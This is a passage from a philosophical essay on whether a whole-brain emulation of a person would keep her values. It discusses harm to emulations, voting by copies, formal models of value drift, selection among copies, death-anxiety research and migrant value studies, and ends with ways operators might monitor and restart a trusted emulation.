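If the pain remains, the verdict on causing it should hardly change. Sandberg argues that pinching an emulated mouse's tail involves the same cruelty as pinching a real one's, and proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. An injury can even be worse if the body can be restored, because a torturer can repair the victim and continue indefinitely.

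Fear is also a harm, and an emulation may still feel it even when it knows it can recover. Linssen and Lemmens (2016) argue in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that an uploaded person would still need a body, virtual or robotic, and might still perceive threats to that body as threats to life. A virtual knife could therefore be frightening even if it did no damage.

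The emulation also depends on whoever controls the computer. Ruth's leg will usually heal regardless of what others think of her, but an operator could refuse to restore the emulation's. *Sims and Vulnerability* argues that the vulnerability of emulations is more a question of institutional design than of individual ethics. An emulation with good reason to fear its operator might therefore judge the same virtual injury more harshly than one that could restore itself.

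### One vote for all the copies

In these three cases, a familiar principle gives a new answer. Fairness is harder, because copying can make different parts of the principle conflict.

Suppose a town has 9,000 voters, and one emulation turns itself into 10,000 copies the night before an election. If every copy has a vote, they can outvote the town. Dearnaley proposes in *3. Uploading* that society should instead count the original biological individual, so that all the copies, and the original if still alive, would share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth. Dearnaley thinks this is the only good solution that fits the human sense of fairness. One commenter doubts that the sense of fairness is so specific, since every country restricts who may vote.

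Ruth probably believes both that everyone should count equally and that nobody should be able to manufacture extra influence. Human elections can usually satisfy both, because nobody can produce thousands of adult voters overnight. When voters can be copied, she has to choose between the two beliefs. If Ruth supports Dearnaley's rule and her emulation opposes it, neither has necessarily given up the original beliefs, because Ruth may never have settled which one mattered more.

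Dearnaley's rule is much more plausible for votes than for moral worth. Applied to moral worth, it would give 10,000 copies of Ruth with toothache only one person's claim on a dentist between them. That is hard to accept if each copy feels the pain, and harder still after the copies have spent twenty years making different friends.

Copies that live exactly the same life are a harder case. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2017) asks whether N identical emulated lives are worth about N times as much as one, or no more than one. The lives in Kent's example run on isolated computers with identical surroundings and random events, so nothing distinguishes them from the inside. Bostrom and Shulman think running the same program twice produces twice as much experience. Someone could agree and still think that repeating a life adds no value, and ordinary human morality gives little guidance about who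 is right.

Bostrom and Shulman also distinguish moral status from equal treatment. They suggest that a government might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, even though those copies would matter as much as anyone else. This would protect elections without treating a copy's pain as less important than a person's.

### Courage without danger

Cohen assumes that moral judgement is at least partly a matter of applying general principles. Bertram notes that Cohen's argument is therefore of limited interest to particularists, who reject this assumption. Jonathan Dancy, a leading particularist, argues that a fact can be a reason in one case and no reason in another. If you lent me a book, that is normally a reason for me to return it to you, but not if you stole it from a library. Particularists doubt that any set of rules could capture all such exceptions. They think a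 good person has learned to see what matters in each case. If they are right, Ruth and her emulation may not share a hidden principle that explains their different verdicts.

Virtue ethicists, who begin with character instead of rules, can make a related objection. Aristotle thought it absurd to credit the gods with brave acts. On his view, courage involves fearing the right things to the right degree and standing firm when it matters. An emulation that nothing could harm might sincerely agree that people should face danger for one another, but it wouldn't be courageous just because it agreed. Care might similarly be an ability to respond to need, and so have no content in a world without hunger, illness or accidents. This is a better version of the argument from Byrnes's thread because it doesn't require the emulation's brain to work differently from the original's.

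Pogge (2008), in *COHEN TO THE RESCUE!*, distinguishes principles that mention a fact from principles that apply only if the fact is true. This distinction could help Cohen reply. "If others are in danger, help them" mentions danger, so someone can hold it in a perfectly safe world. Virtue ethicists will answer that holding such a principle isn't the same as being brave.

They are right about that, but a firefighter is still brave on holiday, and an accurate copy would have the firefighter's trained reactions as well as their opinions. An emulation would also face dangers, such as losing months of memories or being controlled by a cruel operator. And Ruth's emulation would still have Nell to care for, who can drown or fall ill however safe the emulation is.

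The objection is stronger when the emulation faces a situation that human experience hasn't prepared it for. It isn't obvious whether walking into a virtual fire is brave if you have a backup from this morning. According to Mandle, Cohen himself found it "bewildering" to say what principles we would affirm for beings like us who normally lived only twenty-four hours. Some emulations might run for about that long. If Ruth's values don't determine what to think about such lives, there may be no answer to whether her emulation's verdict continues or departs from them.

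### How to tell whether a principle has changed

Testers can learn more by asking both minds about the same facts. Let V(P, F) be the verdict of someone with principles P about the facts F, as that person understands them. Ruth's verdict and the emulation's are

V(P₁, F₁) and V(P₂, F₂)

If Ruth and her emulation reach different verdicts, the cause could be their principles, the facts they are judging, or both. To find out, the testers should explain to Ruth exactly how restoring a backup works, then see whether she agrees with the emulation about a victim who has one. They should also ask the emulation about a victim who has no backup and compare its verdict with Ruth's original one. If the verdicts match in both cases, the original disagreement probably came from the facts.

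Cohen used a similar test on objections to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise happiness. As Johannsen explains, someone might oppose it because it could lead a society to adopt slavery. If she drops the objection after learning that slavery would never maximise happiness, she was worried about what would happen if people followed the principle. If she says that happiness would be a bad reason for slavery even if slavery did maximise it, she rejects the principle itself.

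The equivalent test for the emulation is to tell it that the backup is corrupt. If it is horrified and tries to stop the deletion, it still thinks killing is wrong. If it understands that the victim will be gone for good and doesn't mind, its principle has probably changed. Testers could also check whether it judges its own case by the same standard. If it calls deletion trivial for others but murder for itself, even though all of them have equally good backups, it is making an exception that the facts don't explain.

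A value can also change while someone keeps all the same principles. On Johannsen's account, basic principles tell people to do something to the extent that they reasonably can, so people can balance one principle against another. Suppose that Ruth would give up a holiday to spare a stranger a week of pain, but her emulation, with just as much to lose, would not give up an afternoon. Both would say that suffering is bad, but if the difference lasted, the emulation would care less about suffering than Ruth does. Similarly, the volunteers who took citalopram weighed pain against money differently while still caring about both.

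As with Paul, real choices would be better evidence than answers to imaginary cases. The most revealing choices for Ruth's emulation might be those that affect Nell, who has no backup. If the emulation dismissed a danger to Nell as risking only a few lost memories, the testers should first remind it that nobody could restore her. If it understood that and still didn't care, no new fact about emulations would explain the change.

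## Would the values last once the emulation lives in different conditions?

Even if Ruth's emulation passes every test at the end of its first year, testers might find a very different mind after thirty years. Value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about for its own sake, can happen even to a perfect copy, because the same update rules will shape a brain differently if it lives a different life.

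### A value that stops paying off

Take Ruth's love of gardening, which she does for its own sake. Let V be the strength of this value, let r be how rewarding an afternoon in the garden turns out to be, and let a be a small number that sets how fast she learns. After each afternoon, V moves a fraction a of the way towards r:

V(t+1) = V(t) + a(r − V(t))

Psychologists use rules like this to describe how animals come to expect food after a bell.

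Ruth and her emulation both start at V = 1, and a is 0.01 for both. Ruth's garden keeps giving her r = 1, so there is no gap to close and V stays where it is. The emulation gardens in a virtual world where nothing ever wilts, and it gets nothing out of it, so r = 0. Each afternoon removes 1% of whatever strength is left, and after n afternoons

V(n) = 0.99ⁿ

After 69 afternoons, the emulation has lost half the value. After 100, Ruth's is still at 1 and the emulation's is at about 0.37. The engineers made no mistake, since both minds follow the same rule at the same speed.

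A milder change in conditions has a smaller effect. If the virtual garden gives r = 0.8, V falls towards 0.8 and is still 0.87 after 100 afternoons. The loss is also reversible. If the operators connect the emulation to a robot that can dig real soil after 100 dull afternoons, r returns to 1, and another 100 afternoons bring V back up to about 0.77.

In the model, caring is a running average of past rewards, which may be roughly right for a hobby but describes love poorly. A widower who still tends his wife's grave after thirty years has had no reward from her since she died, so the model predicts that he would have stopped caring decades ago. If his memories of her are themselves rewarding, then the reward r depends partly on what is already in his head, and an emulation of him would have the same memories.

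The model also leaves out what people do on purpose about their own values. Ruth's emulation might notice that it is losing interest in gardening, decide that it minds, and join a club of other gardeners. Suppose that these efforts move V a fraction c of the way back towards 1 at each step:

V(t+1) = V(t) + a(r − V(t)) + c(1 − V(t))

If r is still 0, V now settles at c/(a + c), which is 0.75 if c is 0.03, instead of falling to 0. Commitment can therefore hold a value fairly steady in conditions that give it no support, but if the emulation stops making the effort, c drops to 0 and V starts to fall again.

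An emulation that expected its values to drift could make preserving them its first project. It would have to start early, because its judgment about which values are worth preserving would be changing too. Reflection can also speed up change. An emulation that thought hard about why it valued gardening might conclude that it had only ever liked the fresh air, and come to value gardening less.

### No hunger, no old age and a great many copies

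An emulation with a simulated body could feel hungry and tired, but its operators could switch off either feeling. It would not grow old unless somebody made it. Some people think that a mind without such needs would soon stop wanting what humans want, since humans spend so much of their lives getting food, shelter and company. Comfortable people are a partial counterexample. A student with a full fridge and a warm room may never have worried about survival, yet she has friends, ambitions and a conscience. She still enjoys her dinner, though, so she is only partly like a mind with no needs.

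In *The Values and Directions of Uploaded Minds* (2014), Nicole Olson treats uploading as a tipping point, after which minds could discard whole classes of valued things and come to value new ones. This is easy to imagine for things that are merely useful. Ruth's emulation would have no reason to care about its pension if it never had to retire. It is less obvious that the emulation would stop caring about things Ruth valued for their own sake.

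Oesterheld lists many more predictions, mostly from Hanson's *The Age of Em*. Some are about changes in what each emulation thinks. For example, people who eat animals have a motive for believing that animals don't matter much. Emulations wouldn't need to farm animals or test drugs on them, so they might find it easier to care about animals. Other predictions are about changes in the mix of emulations that exist, or in what the same values lead to. The table sorts a few of these predictions.

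| Prediction | Reason | What would change |
|---|---|---|
| More concern for animals | Emulations don't eat them or need drugs tested on them | What each emulation cares about |
| Less concern for nature | Destroying nature would not kill emulations | Mostly how useful nature is to them |
| Less charity for schools and hospitals | Emulations need them less | Where the same generosity goes |
| More approval of a life with little leisure | Employers order copies of hard workers | Which emulations exist |
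| Less support for war | Most emulations would have the experience of people of about 50 or older | What each emulation cares about, as it might with age in a human |

Oesterheld reports Hanson's view that emulations would be poor, and that poverty would push them back towards the values of traditional farmers, such as self-sacrifice, patriotism and respect for authority. Hanson thinks people with these values are more comfortable with war. Poverty would therefore work against the calming effect of their greater age, and nobody knows which effect would be larger. Oesterheld expects more government regulation of emulations than Hanson does, which could prevent much of the poverty.

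Competition among copies could change a population's values much faster than experience changes any one mind. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that fast, cheap copying could make Darwinian evolution of human values a powerful force again. Suppose that one emulation in a hundred is happy to work every waking hour. In each round of hiring, the number of these emulations doubles while the number of others stays the same. After ten rounds, the share who are happy to work all the time is

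(0.01 × 2¹⁰) / (0.01 × 2¹⁰ + 0.99) ≈ 0.91

Their share of the population has risen from 1% to 91% without any emulation changing its mind. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, mentions the possibility that digital minds would be much like slaves and that selection would favour those who liked it.

Selection could also magnify drift. Imagine a thousand identical emulations of Ruth are put to work in different jobs. After a year, most are still close to Ruth, but a few have become slightly colder and more single-minded, and their employer finds these more productive. If the employer deletes the rest and copies the cold ones, the next thousand start a little further from Ruth. After enough rounds, the emulations could have almost none of Ruth's warmth, even though each one changed only slightly. Someone who wanted to preserve Ruth's values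 would have to control which copies survived, as well as how each one lived.

An emulation's speed could change its choices without changing its values. Hanson points out that to a mind that runs very fast, computers seem slower, the Earth seems bigger and space travel seems to take longer. Interest rates also seem lower, so investing becomes less attractive "for a given set of values". Ruth's emulation might stop saving for this reason without having become less prudent.

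Speed would affect its relationships more. If the emulation ran five times as fast as Ruth, it would live through 45 years while Nell grew from nine to eighteen. A week between phone calls would feel like five weeks, and it would have to slow down to talk to her. It would fit in 500 afternoons of virtual gardening while Ruth had 100 in her real garden, and under the learning rule above, its V would then be below 0.01. It would have drifted no faster by its own clock, but anyone who checked on it once a year would see five years of change.

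These pressures depend on emulations being cheap, and the first ones probably won't be. A realistic emulation might need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips, cost tens of thousands of dollars an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. At that price, nobody would make a thousand copies of Ruth to find the hardest worker. An early emulation would be under more pressure from its strange surroundings than from competition with its copies.

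Those surroundings might drive the emulation insane, which would be worse than changing its values. In *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, Hanson's former student Dourado argues that human minds evolved for hunter-gatherer life and already cope badly with desks and sugar. Dourado puts the rate of severe depression in developed countries at 15%. Living without a body would be a far bigger change, and for every factor the engineers simulated, there might be thousands they had never considered. Dourado therefore expects emulations to go insane quickly, whatever anyone does to help them.

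If this happened, their values would probably not survive, since someone with severe depression can stop caring about nearly everything. But by Dourado's figure, most people stay well in an environment very unlike the one humans evolved in. The argument is strongest for an emulation with no body. An emulation with a good simulated body and a familiar house might face a smaller change than Dourado has in mind, although a missing hormone or an odd sleep pattern could still harm it over years. Nobody can quantify the risk until there is an emulation to observe.

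### Would it still fear death?

The commenter in Byrnes's thread thought that love and courage depend on being mortal. An emulation with good backups might never die, so it might lose any values that depend on mortality. Linssen and Lemmens argue that it would still fear death.

They start from terror management theory in psychology, which holds that people find the thought of their own death overwhelming and so attach themselves to things that will outlast them, such as a religion, a country or a body of work. If this is right, some of Ruth's values are partly a defence against fear, and an emulation that no longer feared death would have less use for them.

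Linssen and Lemmens give several reasons to think that emulations would still fear death. However many backups an emulation has, somebody could delete them all. Lowering the risk of death need not lower the fear of it, because someone who expects to live for 900 years has ten times as much to lose as someone who expects 90. People also get used to new technology quickly, so emulations would probably come to regard any level of safety as normal and demand more. But an emulation on reliable hardware would see less illness and go to fewer funerals, so it would have fewer reminders of death.

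The body matters too. People who steer a robot through its camera soon feel as if they are where the robot is. If an experimenter then holds the robot over a cliff, the operators' skin responds as it does when their own bodies are in danger. This is some evidence that virtual dangers would still frighten an emulation. Linssen and Lemmens also count frustration with a clumsy or limited body as a source of death anxiety. That seems to stretch the term, because someone can be annoyed by a bad knee without thinking about death.

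Together, these points make it plausible that an emulation would have something to fear and would fear it, but they don't show that its other values depend on this fear. Linssen and Lemmens need terror management theory to support that claim, and the evidence for the theory has become much weaker since they wrote.

Researchers usually test the theory by reminding some people of death and seeing whether they defend their culture more strongly. In a well-known 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues asked Americans to think about their own deaths and then judge two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. These people favoured the pro-American writer more than a control group did.

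Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated this experiment with 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants to test whether replications work better when the original researchers help. About half the laboratories worked from the published article without expert advice, and the others followed a procedure that Klein and colleagues had developed with several of the original authors. Neither group found the effect, so the results could not show whether the help made a difference.

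The timing might explain the failure. The laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and the political tension might have made everyone defensive, including the control group. At least one of the original authors had said that they would not run the study at that time. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) analysed the same data in many ways, varying which studies to include and what to assume beforehand, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

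Attempts to replicate the effect at other times and places have also failed. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two failed attempts, one with 101 people in Norway and one with 784 in the United States. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) report several more in *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*. Over 800 studies have tested whether reminders of death shift people's values, according to the blog post *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), but that number is weak evidence if journals mostly published the studies that found an effect. The post suggests that a recent review of these studies may finally discredit the theory.

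One part of the theory has replicated better. *Registered Replication Report* (2025), a study of 3,447 people by 22 laboratories in 11 countries, confirmed that reminding people of death brings death-related thoughts to mind. The effect was stronger when researchers measured it immediately, although the standard experiments include a delay. This finding does not establish whether people then care more about their country or their legacy.

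If the theory is wrong, the commenter's case is weaker too. If thinking about death for a few minutes had reliably made people more patriotic, it would be reasonable to worry about the effect of decades without the threat of death. But we can't conclude that mortality has no effect on values, because everyone in these experiments, including the control group, had known since childhood that they would die. The experiments compared people who had just thought about death with people who had not, and no experiment has compared people who are mortal with people who aren't.

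Linssen and Lemmens also mention a study by Jim Blascovich and Jeremy Bailenson, in which the researchers told participants that a university would keep a virtual likeness of them for future generations. When participants learned this was untrue, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. They may have badly wanted to leave something behind, but they may also have been angry that the researchers had lied to them.

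### Police recruits and people who emigrated

Better evidence about how values drift comes from studies that measured people's values before and after they moved into very different conditions. Most of these studies use questionnaires based on the work of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who divides values into ten broad types, including security, achievement, power and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

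Adults' values seem fairly stable over several years. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed young adults from about age 20 to 28, and *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood* (Milfont, Milojev and Sibley, 2016) followed adults in New Zealand for three years. In both studies, people who cared more than others about something at the start usually still did at the end.

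This kind of stability is less reassuring for emulations than it sounds, because it concerns people's order relative to one another. Suppose three friends rate the importance of honesty at 6, 5 and 4, and years later at 4, 3 and 2. Their order hasn't changed, but all three care less about honesty. If life in a computer changed every emulation's values by the same amount, a study of their rank order would find no change. For an emulation, we need to know how much its values themselves change.

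Studies of migrants come closer to this situation. In *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (2011), Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo measured the values of Ingrian Finns, people of Finnish descent living in Russia, before and after they moved to Finland. After the move, universalism and security had become more important to them, and power and achievement less. But *Rebound Effect in Personal Values* (2013), by the same researchers, found that about two years after migration, the migrants' values had shifted back towards their earlier levels. So part of the first change may have been a reaction to the upheaval of moving.

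If emulations behaved like these migrants, a test in the first few months might show more change than would last. Ruth's emulation might be preoccupied with its security at first, because it had just learned that strangers could delete it, and then relax as years passed without anyone doing so.

In *Value Stability and Change During Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) asked whether people's values suit a new way of life because that life changes their values or because they chose a life that suited the values they already had. They followed new police recruits, psychology and business students, and Poles who had moved to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new situation early on. The clearest signs that the situation was changing people's values were among the migrants, whose lives had changed in the most ways.

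The first of these findings is mildly reassuring about people who volunteer for emulation. They would probably already like the idea of living in a computer, much as police recruits tend to care about what police work involves, so there would be less of a gap between their values and their new life for experience to close. The finding is not reassuring about someone whose family had them scanned without asking them.

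The finding about migrants suggests the opposite. If values change more when more of life changes, an emulation's values should change more than those of someone who moves from Warsaw to London. The migrant still eats, sleeps, catches colds and gets older, and can go home. But this extends a pattern from three kinds of human life to conditions far outside them. The effect of changing everything at once might be much larger than the pattern suggests, or it might level off.

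These studies also lasted only years, whereas an emulation could run for centuries. The questionnaires measure very general values. A migrant can come to care less about achievement while still loving the same people, and no score for security or universalism would show whether Ruth's emulation still loved Nell. Still, the studies make it unlikely that a change of surroundings, however large, would wipe out a person's values within months. Adults who lose their country, language and job keep most of what they cared about, and the emulation would start with an adult brain.

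### How much would Ruth have changed anyway?

If the emulation's values have changed after thirty years, testers will probably compare them with Ruth's values on the day of the scan. This makes emulation look worse than it is, because Ruth's values would have changed over thirty years too.

The gardening example shows the difference. Suppose that Ruth's knees get worse after the scan, so that her own garden gives her only r = 0.6. After 100 afternoons, her V is

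0.6 + 0.4 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.75

The emulation gets nothing from its virtual garden, so its love of gardening is at 0.37, as before. It has lost 0.63 since the scan, but Ruth has lost 0.25 in the same period, so only 0.38 of the emulation's loss comes from its different life. In other cases the emulation could stay closer to Ruth's original values than Ruth does. If it had virtual knees that never hurt and a garden it enjoyed, it would still love gardening as much as Ruth did on the day of the scan, while Ruth had partly given it up.

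We could also compare the emulation with the person Ruth would have become if she had lived its life herself. If the copy is perfect, the two should differ only because of noise. Ruth would also have lost interest after 100 afternoons in a virtual garden that bored her. In this sense the change in values comes from Ruth's own character, as it would if she had moved abroad and come to prefer the food there.

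Some of these changes would not be losses. A four-year-old may love her wooden blocks more than anything, and at forty she doesn't want that feeling back. Ruth might hope that a longer life would make her emulation more patient, or less concerned with what the neighbours think. Before the scan, she could write down which changes she would welcome and which she would hate. The list would be incomplete, since she can't foresee what the emulation will learn, but it would let testers tell a Ruth who had grown wiser from one who had stopped caring about her daughter.

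Which of these comparisons is right depends on the purpose. Nell, who wants to know whether the emulation is still like her mother, will compare it with her mother as she is now. An engineer looking for faults needs to know how Ruth would have responded to the same life. Someone who gave the emulation a position of power because of Ruth's good character needs it to keep the values it was chosen for, even if Ruth would have lost them too.

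### Trusting an emulation for years

Byrnes's route to a good future depends on the last kind of comparison, because it gives great responsibility to copies of unusually decent people. Someone can accept that a copy is perfect and still doubt that it would stay trustworthy in extremely unusual circumstances. All our evidence that Ruth is decent comes from ordinary life. She has returned lost wallets and sat up with sick relatives, but she has never been able to make a thousand copies of herself, live for centuries, or do a week's thinking while her opponents slept for a night.

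This doubt is reasonable, and a better scan would not remove it, because nobody knows how Ruth herself would respond. The studies of migrants don't help much either, because they gained no great power over others and still had to answer to neighbours, employers and police. An emulation in charge of something important might lose those restraints at the same time as its surroundings changed.

But this doubt reflects a lack of evidence, not evidence that emulations would go bad. It applies to some extent to any human who takes on a job that nobody has done before. We usually deal with that by limiting people's terms and monitoring them, and both would be easier with an emulation. Its operators could save it on the first day, let it work for a short time, then restart it from the saved copy. Under the learning rule above, V never falls below about 0.90 in an emulation that restarts every ten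 steps, even in conditions that would eventually reduce V to zero.

Restarting has serious drawbacks. The emulation would lose everything it had learned, including the reasons for its own decisions, so it would be useless for any job that takes years to understand. If each restart is what Sandberg called a partial death, it would also be a cruel way to treat a colleague. Whoever controlled the restarts would have great power over the emulation, so people would have to trust the operators as well.

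Operators could instead keep the saved copy as a standard, waking it each year to show it what the working emulation had decided and why, and to ask whether it approved. Nobody can do this with a human official, because there is no saved copy of the official's younger self to ask. The fresh copy might object only because it lacked the working emulation's experience, so a disagreement would not prove that anything had gone wrong. But if the working emulation could no longer explain its decisions to a copy with Ruth's exact values, people would have good reason to look more closely.

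Operators could also change the emulation's conditions. If drift depends on what the emulation's life rewards, it would help to give it a life in which Ruth's values were still useful, with regular visits from Nell, friends who weren't copies of itself, and work at human speed. This would make the emulation less useful to anyone who wanted a tireless genius. It also wouldn't protect Ruth's values from the other half of Byrnes's proposal, which was to make the emulations more capable. Operators who alter an emulated brain to make it cleverer change how it responds to experiences as well as the experiences it has, so we can't predict what the altered mind would care about from Ruth's past behaviour or from studies of migrants.
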